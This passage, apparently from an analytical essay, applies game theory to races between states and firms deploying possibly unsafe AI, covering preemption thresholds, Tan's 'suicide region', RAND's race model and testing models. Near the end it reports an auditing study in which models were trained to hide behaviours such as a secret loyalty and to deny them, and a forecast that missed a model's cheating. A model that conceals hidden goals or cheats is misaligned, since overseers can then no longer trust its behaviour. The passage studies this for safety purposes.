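These are equal when *p* is 2/2.3, or 87%. Below 87%, each firm would rather learn the truth before paying than earn the extra 0.3 of revenue, while above it, so little doubt remains that each would rather have the revenue. In general, the game switches when *p* equals the cost of investing divided by the sum of that cost and the first investor's extra revenue. The more a side can lose by going first, the more confident it has to be before it joins a race.

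The firms start with a belief of 50%, and each signal is correct 70% of the time. A firm that could be sure of going first would invest once its belief reached 51%. What happens depends on how many more good signals than bad ones have arrived:

| Good signals minus bad | Belief that the project is good | What each firm does |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | waits for more news |
| 1 | 70% | invests with probability 45% |
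| 2 | 84% | invests with probability 76% |
| 3 | 93% | invests immediately |

The middle two rows show the war of attrition. After the first good signal, there is a 30% chance that neither firm invests. If the next signal is bad, the belief falls back to 50% and the contest pauses. If it is good, the firms become more willing to go first.

A third good signal would raise the firms' belief that the project is good past 87%, and in this example also past 91%. Above 91%, a firm would rather invest alongside its rival without knowing whether the project is good than wait to find out and invest second. Both then invest at once, and if the project is bad, both lose their money. If the first investor's advantage were larger, neither firm would have waited. For example, if the second investor earned 11 instead of 13, the game would switch at a belief of 47%, which is below the starting point.

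Signal quality affects which game the firms play. When good information arrives often, firms have less to learn from watching a rival, and Thijssen and colleagues show that they then race as soon as investing becomes attractive. If information is poor and rare, the first investor's experience is valuable, so the firms start with a war of attrition. Two states that both trust the same improved safety test might therefore stop waiting for each other, even if the test doesn't change their estimate of the average risk.

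Better information can also reduce total welfare, which here means the firms' profits plus the benefit to consumers. The paper calculates this for a race in which investing costs 5 and the firms begin with a 40% belief that the project is good. If each signal is right about 57% of the time, one good signal makes the firms indifferent between going first and going second, and they almost never both invest at once. If signals are right 60% of the time, the chance that both invest at once is one third. Above about 63%, they always do, because neither firm is willing to go second. As signals improve from about 57% to 63%, it becomes more likely that both firms will lose their money on a bad project, so total welfare falls. Above that range, welfare rises again because mistakes become rarer, but it stays below what a single firm with no rival would produce.

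Thijssen and colleagues then simulated a thousand markets with poor information and a thousand with good information. On average, society did better with two competing firms when information was poor and with a single firm when information was good. When there is a lot to learn by waiting, a single firm waits, while competitors invest too soon.

These welfare results cover only contests that begin as races. The authors could not solve the war of attrition in the same way, but they expect firms to invest too late in it, since each hopes to benefit from the other's risk. The welfare measure also counts a failure only as wasted investment. If a failed deployment hurts people outside the two firms, two simultaneous failures are worse than the model implies, and some of the delay in a war of attrition may be useful.

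The game can also change in the opposite direction. In *Pioneer, Early Follower or Late Entrant*, Chen, Ishida and Mukherjee (2021) combine market competition with learning from others' entry, and find that going first is better early on and going second is better later. Checking the curves at one date is therefore not enough to show that a standoff will last.

### Rushing even though going second is better

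Smirnov and Wait (2020), in *Preemption with a Second-Mover Advantage*, show that sides can rush to go first even if F is above L at every date. F and L are the payoffs from going second and going first *on the same date*. A side deciding whether to wait has to compare going first now with going second later, and by then the payoff from going second may have dropped.

In a small example, A and B can each deploy on one of three dates, and both get nothing if neither deploys.

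| Date | A goes first | A goes second | B goes first | B goes second |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4 | 5 | 1 | 2 |
| 2 | 2 | 3 | 5 | 6 |
| 3 | 6 | 7 | 3 | 4 |

On every date, each side would rather go second than first. A's best date for going first is date 3, when it would get 6. But B can get at most 4 by waiting for date 3, so B will deploy on date 2 and get 5, leaving A with 3. A therefore deploys on date 1 and gets 4, and B gets 2. The rush makes both worse off than if they had waited until date 3 and A had then deployed, which would have given A 6 and B 4.

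This requires payoffs that rise and fall more than once, or that fall for one side while they rise for the other. Smirnov and Wait allow for both and find cases in which one firm enters immediately although it would have done better to wait. Their earlier paper, *Blocking entry in a timing game with asymmetric players* (2018), describes a firm that expects its rival to enter first and so enters even earlier, possibly with worse technology. In their example, two technologies mature at different times, so a firm's payoff from going first peaks twice.

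AI payoffs could have this shape. A state might have a usable system now and expect a much safer one in two years, while its rival's best opportunity falls between those dates because a new data centre will open or an election is due. Before predicting that both sides will wait, an analyst should list the dates when each side's prospects jump and check whether either side would rather deploy now than go second on one of those dates.

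## Asking who bears the harm if the first deployment fails

In the running example, the first deployer loses 100 if alignment fails, and the second deployer gets 60. Changing only the second deployer's payoff after a failure changes the race a great deal. If it gets 0, the L and F curves cross after 1.8 years instead of 2.4, and one side deploys with a 41% risk of failure instead of 30%. If it loses 50, they cross after 1.1 years, at a risk of 58%. If it loses 100, like the first deployer, L is above F on every date after the first day, so the undercutting never reaches a stopping point.

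Making the harm larger has no effect on the race if both sides bear it equally. Suppose each side loses 1,000 if the system fails. A developer with no rival would then wait until the risk had fallen to about 1.5% instead of 8%. But going first is still better than going second by 70(1 − *x*), because the first mover gets 100 and the second gets 30 if the system works, and both lose 1,000 if it fails.

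### Tan's two thresholds

Tan built a model around this effect in 2025 and revised it in May 2026. Two states compete to deploy AGI. A safe system is worth *V*, and the system is safe with probability *p*. The second deployer gets a share *S* of the prize. Deploying costs the first deployer *I*, and an alignment failure costs each side *D*. The expected payoffs are

first deployer: (1 − *S*)*pV* − (1 − *p*)*D* − *I*

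second deployer: *SpV* − (1 − *p*)*D*

A side would rather go first than second once *V* passes the preemption threshold, where the two payoffs are equal:

*V* = *I* / ((1 − 2*S*)*p*)

The expected harm, (1 − *p*)*D*, is in both payoffs and cancels. It doesn't cancel when a side asks whether deploying is better than getting nothing. Setting the first deployer's payoff to zero gives the survival threshold:

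*V* = (*I* + (1 − *p*)*D*) / ((1 − *S*)*p*)

If *I* = 10, *S* = 0, *p* = 0.8 and *D* = 500, the preemption threshold is 12.5 and the survival threshold is 137.5. At *V* = 50, a state that deploys has an expected payoff of −70, and a state that lets its rival deploy has one of −100. The state therefore loses less on average by deploying than by letting its rival take the same risk and keep the prize. Tan calls the range between the thresholds the "suicide region". Raising *D* to 5,000 raises the survival threshold to 1,262.5 but leaves the preemption threshold at 12.5, so a worse catastrophe widens the region without delaying deployment.

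The probability of failure still matters a little, because a failed system earns no prize. With *p* at 0.5, the thresholds are 20 and 520. The Lowy Institute's *Nuclear fallacy*, a version of the argument for policymakers, goes too far in concluding that the rational move is to ignore the risk, because a state in the model ignores the size of the catastrophe but still considers the chance of losing its prize.

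The region exists whenever the preemption threshold is below the survival threshold. For *S* below one half, multiplying out that inequality gives

(1 − *p*)*D* > *S* × *I* / (1 − 2*S*)

In a winner-takes-all race, *S* is zero and any expected harm is enough. If the second deployer gets a fifth of the prize, the expected harm has to exceed 3.3, and in the example it is 100. The gap closes only when *S* reaches about 48%. (Tan's printed condition still contains *V*, although neither threshold depends on it. Tan also subtracts the thresholds in the wrong order when showing that the region grows with *D*, which gives the wrong sign. The conclusion itself is right.)

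Even the survival threshold is too low for the two states together, because each counts only the harm to itself. Someone deciding for both would count *D* twice and require a *V* of 262.5.

Tan marks the present race with a dot inside the region, but only as an illustration, because nobody has measured *V* or *D*. Tan also notes that the race between the United States and China sped up in 2024 and 2025 just as experts were warning of catastrophe. That fits the model, but it could also have happened because governments didn't believe the warnings. The two explanations call for different responses, since better evidence of danger would slow down a government that doubts the risk, but not one in the race Tan models.

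### When the second deployer bears only part of the harm

Tan's basic model covers only harm that both sides bear in full. The model extends easily to cases in between, although the following extension is not Tan's. Let the second deployer bear a share *f* of the harm, and keep *S* at zero. Its payoff becomes −*f*(1 − *p*)*D*, and the preemption threshold becomes

*V* = (*I* + (1 − *f*)(1 − *p*)*D*) / *p*

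| Share of the harm that the second deployer bears, *f* | Preemption threshold | Survival threshold |
|---|---|---|
| 1 (fully shared) | 12.5 | 137.5 |
| 0.9 | 25 | 137.5 |
| 0.5 | 75 | 137.5 |
| 0 (fully private) | 137.5 | 137.5 |

When the harm is fully private, the gap closes, and neither side prefers going first until deploying is worth something in itself. Small departures from full sharing matter if *D* is large. For example, the threshold is twice as high for a second deployer that escapes a tenth of the harm as for one that escapes none.

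*f* is an average over different kinds of failure. Tan's examples of limited disasters include a program that cuts power to hospitals to balance an electricity grid, which would mostly hurt the country running it, and a trading agent that sets off a worldwide financial crash. Suppose a system has an 18% chance of a local failure that costs only its deployer 100, and a 2% chance of a global one that costs each side 5,000. The expected harm to the deployer is 18 + 100 = 118. But only the 18 enters the preemption threshold, which is 35, while the survival threshold is 160. Only the local failures slow the race, even though they make up less than a sixth of the deployer's expected harm.

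An analyst has to check whether the *same* state would suffer differently depending on who deployed first. If it wouldn't, the harm cancels in that state's comparison, even if the other state would suffer more or less. Suppose a failure would reduce A's payoff by 1,000 and B's by 500. Each state's loss is the same whoever deploys, so it cancels when that state compares going first with letting its rival go first. Tan describes the harm as cancelling because it appears identically in every player's payoff, which makes equality between the states sound necessary when it isn't.

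### The contrast with nuclear deterrence

Tan uses the model to explain why fear of a nuclear war might restrain two states when fear of an AI catastrophe does not. In Tan's nuclear version, *p* is the chance that a first strike destroys the enemy's arsenal before it can retaliate. A state that waits survives and gets about zero. The threshold for striking is then

*V* = (*I* + (1 − *p*)*D*) / *p*

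With the same numbers, the threshold is 137.5. It rises with *D* and as retaliation becomes more certain. If a first strike has only a 10% chance of working, the threshold is 4,600.

This formula treats the harm as fully private, but a failed first strike would also harm the country it hit. The waiting state gets zero only because Tan assumes that its rival waits too. In the AI version, the waiting state gets −100 because its rival deploys. Part of the contrast therefore comes from different assumptions about the rival, not from differences between the technologies.

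A 2026 forum post, *The AI Race Is Not a Prisoner's Dilemma*, treats the nuclear case more evenly. In its example, a state gets 0 if neither side strikes and −2 if it strikes alone and suffers retaliation. If the other side strikes, the state gets −4 by striking too and −5 by holding back, because its own strike weakens the attack. Deterrence then works only if each side expects the other to refrain. The post argues that the AI race has much the same structure.

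### A side that thinks itself safer

A state may believe that its own system is more likely to be safe than its rival's. Tan writes the two probabilities as *p*(self) and *p*(rival). With *S* at zero, the advantage of going first is

*p*(self) × *V* − *I* + *D* × (*p*(self) − *p*(rival))

Tan calls the last term the saviour premium. It is the harm a state expects to prevent by keeping its rival from deploying. The preemption threshold falls to

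*V* = (*I* − *D* × (*p*(self) − *p*(rival))) / *p*(self)

Here *D* matters again, but it makes the state hurry. If a state rates its own system at 80% and its rival's at 79%, the threshold falls from 12.5 to 6.25. If it rates the rival's at 78%, the threshold is zero. A difference of two percentage points, which no existing test could measure, is enough to make the state deploy a system whose only value is that it arrives before the rival's. This motive grows stronger the more a government fears catastrophe.

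Tan finds such reasoning in public statements by Amodei, Elon Musk and Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI. Rivals can all reason this way at once. If two states each give themselves an 80% chance of success and the other 70%, each calculates that going first is worth an additional 50, and at least one of them is wrong.

The formula also applies when a state thinks its rival's system is safer. If it rates its own system at 80% and its rival's at 90%, its threshold is 75, because going first would replace a safer deployment with a riskier one. In general, including when harm is only partly shared, a larger catastrophe slows a state down if it is more likely to suffer the harm by going first, and speeds it up if it is more likely to suffer the harm by going second. For a state that rates its own system at 80% and its rival's at 70%, fear of catastrophe slows it down when *f* is below two thirds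 and speeds it up when *f* is higher.

The premium depends on the first deployment stopping the rival, which it does in Tan's model because the game ends when one side deploys. If the rival still deploys its less safe system, the first deployer has only added a risk of its own. If the two systems have 80% and 70% chances of being safe and fail independently, the chance of at least one failure is 44%, compared with 30% if only the rival deploys. A government that wants to go first for safety reasons should therefore be able to explain how its deployment would keep the rival's system from being used.

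### Whether the rush really follows

Tan's preemption threshold compares going first with going second but omits the outcome in which nobody deploys, which is worth zero to each side. At a *V* of 50, a state that is sure its rival will never deploy gets −70 from deploying and 0 from waiting, so it waits. The same is true of its rival, so mutual waiting is an equilibrium in the middle of the region where Tan expects a rush.

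The payoffs also show what happens if both try to deploy at once. Suppose a coin toss decides who counts as first. At a *V* of 50, each expects −85, which is better than the −100 from holding back. Repeating the calculation for other values gives four cases:

| Value of a safe system, *V* | Best reply if the rival will never deploy | Best reply if the rival is about to deploy | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
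| Below 12.5 | wait | wait | neither deploys |
| 12.5 to 137.5 | wait | deploy | two equilibria: both wait, or both rush |
| 137.5 to 262.5 | deploy | deploy | both rush, though both would be better off waiting |
| Above 262.5 | deploy | deploy | both rush, and both gain on average |

Tan's region is the second row. The rush there is one possible outcome, and it happens only if someone is expected to deploy.

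There is good reason to expect that, however. Tan assumes that systems become safer as research continues, and that the survival threshold falls as they do. Suppose *V* is fixed at 100. At *p* = 0.8, deploying has an expected payoff of −30, so a state with a patient rival would hold off. Once *p* passes 0.85, deploying is worthwhile even if the rival would never have done so. Both states can foresee that date, so each has reason to deploy slightly before the other. The same reasoning then applies to each earlier date, back to the present, because even at *p* = 0.8 the −30 from deploying is much better than the −100 from being beaten.

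Steg's general theory of preemption contains the same condition. In a period when both sides would rather be first than second, a race starts if either plans to go first during that period, for example because it would do worse in any later equilibrium. Steg also assigns a payoff to the case in which nobody ever invests, so never moving is one of the alternatives. If deployment would never be worthwhile for a lone state, because *V* stayed too low or safety research stalled, the unraveling would have no date to start from and both sides could wait indefinitely. Steady progress on safety creates such a date, when going ahead will be reasonable.

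The chain of reasoning may still be too long to believe. With *V* at 100, it doesn't stop until *p* = 0.1, where a state would knowingly accept a 90% chance of failure and both sides would expect −450. It also requires many closely spaced opportunities to deploy. Suppose the states can act only today, at *p* = 0.8, or in a year, at *p* = 0.9. If both wait, both will deploy next year, and with a coin toss deciding who goes first, each expects −10. Deploying today gives −30, so each will wait if it expects the other to wait. They could still rush to deploy today, but the reasoning no longer forces them to.

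Tan's argument is therefore strongest shortly before deployment becomes worthwhile, when a state can imagine its rival deploying the next week, and much weaker as a claim about what two states must do years earlier.

### The prisoner's dilemma and the coordination game

In the earlier example, two states each get 6 if both wait. If deploying alone yields 7, the game is a *prisoner's dilemma*, because each state does better by deploying whatever its rival does. If deploying alone yields 5, it is a *coordination game*, sometimes called a stag hunt or a trust dilemma, and a state does better by deploying only if its rival deploys.

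*A Prisoner's Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence* (Abraham, Kavner and Moon, 2025), published by the research organisation RAND, presents a model that can take either form. Two countries each choose between developing AGI at a baseline pace and accelerating by putting less effort into reducing risk. Exactly one country gets there first and receives *A*, while the other receives *B*. If both choose the same pace, each has an even chance of being first. If only one accelerates, the slower country's chance drops to *x*, which is less than one half. If either country accelerates, both lose *c*, which represents the harm from misuse, loss of control or conflict between great powers.

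A country that accelerates while its rival keeps to the baseline gains (0.5 − *x*)(*A* − *B*) from its better chance of winning, and loses *c*. If the gain is larger, the game is a prisoner's dilemma. If *c* is larger, it is a coordination game. For example, let *A* be 100, *B* be 0 and *x* be 0.2, so the gain is 30:

| Choices | Payoffs if *c* = 20 | Payoffs if *c* = 100 |
|---|---|---|
| Both keep to the baseline | 50 each | 50 each |
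| One accelerates | 60 for it, 0 for the other | −20 for it, −80 for the other |
| Both accelerate | 30 each | −50 each |

Accelerating against a patient rival raises a country's payoff from 50 to 60 when *c* is 20, but lowers it to −20 when *c* is 100. A large shared harm can therefore make restraint stable, which seems to contradict Tan.

The two models agree more than this suggests. If the rival is accelerating, both countries will suffer *c* whether or not the other country accelerates too. So *c* cancels, as *D* does for Tan, and accelerating is the best reply however large *c* is. In the right-hand column, −50 is still better than −80. Abraham and colleagues point out that a country in any of their games will want to accelerate if it believes its rival will.

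Tan, who takes the rival's acceleration as given, attributes the disagreement to the RAND model describing states before a race begins, when each can still choose to cooperate. The models also differ in what a state gives up by holding back. In the RAND model, if both countries stay at the baseline, each keeps an even chance of the prize and nobody incurs *c*. Tan's states have no safe option on any given day, only the prospect of a safer system later. A proposal to slow down and test more is therefore closer to the RAND model, while a standoff between two states with systems ready to deploy is closer to Tan's.

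The RAND result also requires both countries to have the same view of the danger, because one sceptical government is enough to cause the rush that Tan assumes. Suppose one government thinks *c* is 100 and the other thinks it is 20. The less worried government accelerates whatever the other does. If the more worried government knows this, its best reply is to accelerate too, for an expected payoff of −50 instead of −80.

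In a repeated version of the model, AGI may or may not arrive in each round, and countries can threaten to accelerate permanently if the other does so once. This threat can sustain restraint even in the prisoner's dilemma with *c* at 20. If a country cares only about the final prize, accelerating once raises its payoff by 10 if AGI arrives in that round, but lowers it by 20 if AGI does not, because both countries accelerate from then on. The threat works as long as the chance of AGI in each round is below two thirds. The threat loses its effect near the end of a race, which is when Tan's argument is strongest, and it depends on each country noticing what the other has done.

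Others have defended the coordination view on the ground that the danger is very large. Katzke and Futerman's *The Manhattan Trap* (2025) argues that a race to superintelligence is a trust dilemma, with one equilibrium in which both states cooperate and another in which neither does. *The AI Race Is Not a Prisoner's Dilemma* calculates how likely doom must be for the race to become a coordination game. The threshold is 10% if doom is nine times as bad as winning is good, and 1% if it is 99 times as bad. It does not depend on how bad losing to the rival would be.

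The crossover is the same as Tan's survival threshold when the deployment cost is zero. Both mark the point at which deploying alone stops being worthwhile. At higher risk, Tan describes states rushing into a bad bet, while in the post, states would hold back if each could be sure the other would too. The payoffs allow both outcomes, so an estimate of the chance of doom can't show which to expect. An analyst needs evidence about what each government expects the other to do.

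### When one side's restraint lowers the risk

The harm cancels out in Tan's model because waiting does not make the catastrophe less likely. *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* drops that assumption. In its model, a state that pauses can still win, and if it does, its system is safe. In a winner-takes-all race between equally capable states, with the paper's lower setting for technological uncertainty, the risk of catastrophe is 15% if both race. If one pauses while its rival races, it still wins 18% of the time, which lowers the risk to about 12%.

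That small reduction is enough to make the best choice depend on the size of the harm. If the harm is more than 1.6 times the value of a safe win, pausing is the best reply to a rival that pauses. If it is more than 8.9 times that value, pausing is the best reply even to a rival that races. Between those thresholds, the states are in a coordination game. In the paper's setting with more uncertainty about the technology, the thresholds fall to about 0.8 and 2.2 because cutting corners is a less reliable way to win.

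When both sides share the harm, the frontrunner should pause at a lower level of harm than its rival. If the frontrunner would win 80% of the time at equal effort, it should pause once the harm passes 2.9, even if its rival is racing. The rival has less to lose by gambling and will race against a paused frontrunner until the harm passes 3.1, so between 2.9 and 3.1 only the rival races.

Harm that ends the game for everyone can also restrain firms. In *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026), a high enough risk rules out perpetual racing between two firms that see and respond to each other's progress. But each side still gets only part of the benefit of its own caution. *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (Gan, 2026) separates the effect of this shortfall from that of the contest for the prize. In an illustrative model, three racing laboratories get through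 the dangerous period in 18 months, while a common rule on research would stretch it to 69 months. If full speed carries a 75% chance of catastrophe, the contest accounts for 65% of the additional risk from racing. At 25%, it accounts for 44%, and the larger part comes from laboratories disregarding the danger they create for others. A single laboratory that holds back does not slow the race in this model, because the others gain as much from speed as before.

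## Adding safety tests and similar designs to the calculation

The running example gives the second deployer 60 whenever the first deployment fails, which assumes that it learns the same amount from every failure. In practice, what a waiting side learns about its own system depends on how good its tests are and how similar its design is to its rival's. Choi and colleagues include both factors, and the advantage of going first, in one model.

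### The parts of the model

Two equal firms each deploy in the first period ("early"), in the second ("late"), or never. A safe system earns 1 per period for a firm that has the market to itself. Six numbers describe everything else:

- *x*, the prior risk, is the chance that a firm's system is unsafe.
- *L*, the liability, is what an unsafe system costs a firm that has the whole market. (It has nothing to do with the leader's curve L(*t*).)
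- *b*, the test accuracy, is the chance that a test catches an unsafe system. Only a firm that waits has time to test, and a safe system never fails the test.
- ρ, the correlation of designs, runs from 0 to 1. If one system is unsafe, the other is unsafe with probability *x* + ρ(1 − *x*).
- *k* is the market share that the first deployer keeps if its rival enters late. It lies between one half and 1.
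- *d* is the weight of the second period relative to the first.

Each firm's test results stay private. Early deployment shows for certain whether a system is safe, and if it isn't, the firm withdraws it and the damage stops. If both firms deploy early, they split the market equally, so each earns ½ from a safe system and loses *L*/2 from an unsafe one.

If the prior risk is *x* and a test catches a fraction *b* of unsafe systems, a clean result lowers the risk to *x*(1 − *b*)/(1 − *bx*). For example, if the prior risk is 25% and the test catches 90% of unsafe systems, the risk after a clean result is about 3%.

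Competition does harm only if deploying without a test would lose money over a single period, which requires *x* to be above 1/(1 + *L*). With *L* = 4, the risk must be above 20%. At lower risks both firms deploy early, and they would do the same if they decided together.

The baseline is a firm with no rival. With *L* = 4, *b* = 0.9 and equal weight on both periods, it deploys at once if the risk is below 21.7%. Between 21.7% and 71.4%, it tests first and deploys late if the result is clean. At higher risks, it never deploys.

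### Four payoffs and two incentives

Suppose the designs are identical, so ρ = 1 and the systems are either both safe or both unsafe. With *d* = 1, a firm's expected payoffs are

deploys early alone: (1 − *x*)(1 + *k*) − *xL*

deploys early with its rival: (1 − *x*) − *xL*/2

waits while its rival deploys early: (1 − *x*)(1 − *k*)

waits, and so does its rival: ½[(1 − *x*) − (1 − *b*²)*xL*]

A firm that waits while its rival deploys pays no liability, because it learns from the rival's result whether the shared design is safe. If both wait and the design is unsafe, both tests catch the problem with probability *b*². If either test misses it, at least one firm deploys late, and the two firms pay a total of *L*.

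Two comparisons settle what a firm does. If its rival waits, it compares deploying alone with joint waiting, and Choi and colleagues call the difference the preemption incentive. If its rival deploys, it compares deploying too with staying behind, and they call that difference the fear of missing out. With identical designs and *d* = 1, each comparison gives a threshold:

- Deploying is the best reply to a rival that waits if *x* < (*k* + ½) / (*k* + ½ + ½(1 + *b*²)*L*).
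- Deploying is the best reply to a rival that deploys if *x* < 2*k* / (2*k* + *L*).
- Joint early deployment pays the two firms more than joint waiting if *x* < 1 / (1 + *b*²*L*).

With *k* = 0.75 and *L* = 4, four cases show what can happen:

| Risk | Test accuracy | Both deploy early | Deploy alone | Wait while rival deploys | Both wait | Equilibrium |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 25% | 90% | 0.250 | 0.313 | 0.188 | 0.280 | both deploy |
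| 26.5% | 90% | 0.205 | 0.226 | 0.184 | 0.267 | both deploy, or both wait |
| 28% | 75% | 0.160 | 0.140 | 0.180 | 0.115 | one deploys |
| 30% | 75% | 0.100 | 0.025 | 0.175 | 0.088 | neither deploys |

At a 25% risk with the better test, each firm earns more by deploying early whatever the other does, although both would earn more if both waited than if both deployed early. This prisoner's dilemma occurs at risks from 23.6% to 25.7%. Choi and colleagues call the outcome a race to the bottom.

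From 25.7% to 27.3%, the same firms are in a coordination game, in which they may both rush or both wait.

With the 75% test, the order of the thresholds is reversed. Both firms deploy early up to a risk of 27.3%, which is also the better joint choice. From 27.3% to 28.6%, one firm deploys early and the other watches. Each would rather watch, as in a war of attrition, and the payoffs don't determine which one does. Their combined payoff doesn't suffer, because one trial of a shared design reveals as much as two. But if the firms can't agree on who goes first and choose at random, each deploys early with probability 56%, and about one time in five neither does.

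When the risk is between 28.6% and 30.8%, neither firm deploys early, although an early trial would raise their joint profit. At a 30% risk, the two would earn 0.200 together if at least one deployed early, compared with 0.175 if both waited. The firm that ran the trial would get only 0.025 of the 0.200, and its rival would get the rest.

Each of these ranges covers only about one to two percentage points of risk. A rush is possible over a wider range if the first deployer keeps more of the market. In a winner-takes-all contest with the 90% test, both firms are certain to deploy early at risks between 23.6% and 29.3%, and might do so up to 33.3%. Raising the liability moves the race to lower risks but doesn't end it, so a low estimate of the risk isn't evidence that a race is harmless. With *L* = 100 and *k* back at 0.75, both firms deploy early against their joint interest at risks from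 1.2% to 1.4%, and might do so up to 1.5%.

### Where the fear of missing out comes from

The coordination game at 26.5% depends on how the model divides losses. If both firms deploy an unsafe system, each has half the customers and pays half the liability. A firm therefore expects a smaller first-period loss from deploying if its rival deploys too, which makes deploying more attractive than it would be if the rival waited.

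That is reasonable for firms whose liability comes from their own customers. But if two states each ran a misaligned system, each would more likely suffer the full damage. Suppose that every deployer of an unsafe system bears all of *L*, a change that Choi and colleagues don't make. At a 26.5% risk, deploying alongside a rival is then worth −0.325 instead of 0.205, so mutual waiting is the only equilibrium. At 25%, one firm deploys early while the other watches, instead of both deploying early, though the total payoff is still lower than if both had waited.

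Harm that crosses borders has the opposite effect. In the table's third case, with a 28% risk, a 75% test and the model's original division of liability, suppose each side also suffers a tenth of whatever its rival's failure costs the rival. If the rival deploys, waiting is then worth only 0.068, while deploying too is worth 0.104. If the rival waits, deploying is still worth 0.140, while waiting too is worth 0.091. Each side therefore does better by deploying early, whatever its rival does. Even a small amount of shared harm can thus make both sides deploy early when each would otherwise try to go second.

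Fear of missing out can also have causes that the model leaves out. The model's two firms are always level when they decide, but in *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026), participants who lagged were more inclined to choose the unsafe option.

### What a better test changes

At a 25% risk, with identical designs and the earlier values of *k* and *L*, better tests affect the firms in three stages:

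1. If the test catches less than 86.6% of unsafe systems, both firms deploy early, and this is also their best joint choice. Waiting for such a test gains them too little.
2. Between 86.6% and 93.5%, joint waiting would be better, but both still deploy early.
3. Above 93.5%, mutual waiting becomes an equilibrium, although the joint rush remains one too.

A better test can therefore turn a sensible early deployment into a race to the bottom even if the firms act exactly as before, because they are now forgoing a useful test. The joint rush survives even a perfect test because the threshold for joining it, 2*k*/(2*k* + *L*), doesn't depend on *b*. Once a rival with an identical design has deployed, its result settles the outcome, so the firm's own test adds nothing.

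In this example, whether the main danger is a rush or a standoff depends on whether test accuracy is above or below 82%. No one has measured *b* for a real system about to be deployed. The nearest counterpart is in *AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026), which trained hidden behaviours, such as a secret geopolitical loyalty, into 56 language models and taught the models not to admit to them. An AI auditor that could only chat with a model identified the planted behaviour in 35.5% of runs. The best extra tool, which used a second model to write many varied text openings for the audited model to complete, raised this to 58.0%.

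With *b* = 0.58 and the other numbers unchanged, there is no race to the bottom. Both firms deploy early at risks up to 27.3%, but they would do worse if both waited, because so many unsafe systems would pass the test. Weak tests make waiting less useful, so anyone arguing for delay has to show that the extra time will produce better information.

The *AuditBench* results are only a rough guide to *b*. The auditor was Claude Haiku 4.5, a small model, and a stronger one might do better. Results also depended heavily on how the model had learned the behaviour. The best tool succeeded in more than 80% of runs on models that had learned it from documents describing it, but gave little or no improvement on the hardest targets, which had learned it from example conversations and then had robust training against confessing. The auditor also submitted ten guesses per run and succeeded if any of them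 was right. It would have listed ten faults even for a model with none, so the benchmark can't confirm the assumption that safe systems always pass.

Tests of ordinary misbehaviour look better. *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* (Williams, Sheahan and colleagues, 2026) describes a method in which a model awaiting release writes the next reply in real conversations with an older OpenAI model. When the frequency of a kind of misbehaviour changed by at least half, the method predicted the direction of the change correctly in 92% of comparable cases, against 54% for an older test built from difficult prompts. Its largest error for GPT-5.4 was on a form of cheating, which it estimated at 1.7 cases per 100,000 conversations when the actual rate was 35.2.

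A method that samples ordinary conversations is best at finding fairly common behavior, so a system that misbehaved only when it had a rare opportunity to do serious damage could pass. The method also needs records of how people used an earlier AI model. Williams and colleagues found that public chat records still gave useful forecasts, though weaker ones. A developer with many users may therefore have a better test than a rival with few, but the timing-game model gives both firms the same *b*.

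### Why similar designs worsen the race

Intuitively, similar designs should encourage waiting, since a rival's result then reveals more. To see the opposite effect by itself, suppose tests are perfect, so that neither firm can learn anything from the other. Let the risk be 25%, *k* = 0.9, *L* = 4 and *d* = 1:

| Designs | Deploy alone | Both wait | Both deploy early | Wait while rival deploys |
|---|---|---|---|---|
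| Identical (ρ = 1) | 0.425 | 0.375 | 0.250 | 0.075 |
| Independent (ρ = 0) | 0.444 | 0.469 | 0.344 | 0.244 |

With identical designs, each firm does better by deploying early whatever its rival does, so both deploy early. With independent designs, each firm does best by doing the same as its rival, so both deploying and both waiting are equilibria. In both cases, each firm's payoff is 0.125 higher if both wait than if both deploy.

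The difference comes from the chance that both systems are safe, which is 75% for identical designs and 56% for independent ones. If both are safe, the firms compete in the second period, and the early deployer has 90% of the market. If only one is safe, its owner gets the whole market even if it waited. Similar designs make a firm that waits less likely to end up with the only safe system, so it has more reason to deploy early.

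The gain from preemption is *d*(*k* − ½) multiplied by the chance that both systems are safe. A single-period deployment without a test has an expected payoff of 0.75 − 1 = −0.25, so deploying early against a waiting rival is better when the gain exceeds 0.25. In this example, it does when the correlation is above one third.

The intuitive effect also appears when tests are imperfect, but only if the designs are similar enough. Suppose a firm passes its own test and then sees its rival fail. It will hold back only if its updated risk is above 20%. With a prior risk of 28% and a 90% test, passing lowers the risk to about 4%. The rival's failure then raises it to nearly 20% if the correlation is 0.6, and to 100% if the designs are identical. At correlations below about 0.6, watching the rival wouldn't change the firm's decision to deploy.

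Repeating the earlier example for three correlations, with *k* = 0.75, *L* = 4 and a 90% test, gives these thresholds:

| Correlation of designs | Joint waiting is better above | Both are certain to deploy early up to | A joint rush is possible up to |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 22.5% | 24.1% | 27.3% |
| 0.6 | 23.1% | 25.0% | 29.9% |
| 1 | 23.6% | 25.7% | 27.3% |

The range in which a rush is certain widens slightly as designs become more alike. The range in which a rush is possible is widest at a correlation of about 0.6. At that point the designs are similar enough to intensify competition for the market, but the rival's failure is only just informative enough to affect the second deployer's decision. Above that correlation, a firm that expects its rival to go first has a stronger reason to wait and watch.

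Finding that two systems are "fairly similar" therefore doesn't show that the sides will wait for each other. Choi and colleagues expect high correlation because developers adapt most language systems from a few large, general-purpose foundation models. A mid-range correlation may be more relevant for two states that built their systems separately.

### The three regimes

Choi and colleagues also study every combination of test accuracy and correlation, setting *L* and *d* to 1. At that liability, an untested deployment loses money only if the risk is above 50%, so the figures are much higher than in the examples above. They describe three regimes, each a range of risks and first-deployer shares:

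- *Race to the bottom.* The risk is below two thirds and *k* is greater than *x*/(2 − 2*x*). With *k* = 0.75, this means risks from 50% to 60%.
- *Too little entry.* At higher risks, up to 73.2%, firms may hold back although early deployment would raise their joint profit.
- *No distortion.* Above 73.2%, neither firm deploys early, and neither would if they decided together.

The regimes describe the mistake that competition *can* cause at a given risk, but each mistake occurs only for some combinations of test accuracy and correlation. In the race regime with *k* = 0.75, a 55% risk and identical designs, for example, rushing is a mistake only if the test catches more than about 90% of unsafe systems. The classification also assumes that when there are two equilibria, firms choose the one that is better for both. Choi and colleagues note that without this assumption, the danger of a race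 extends much further and can occur in the "too little entry" regime and with entirely independent designs.

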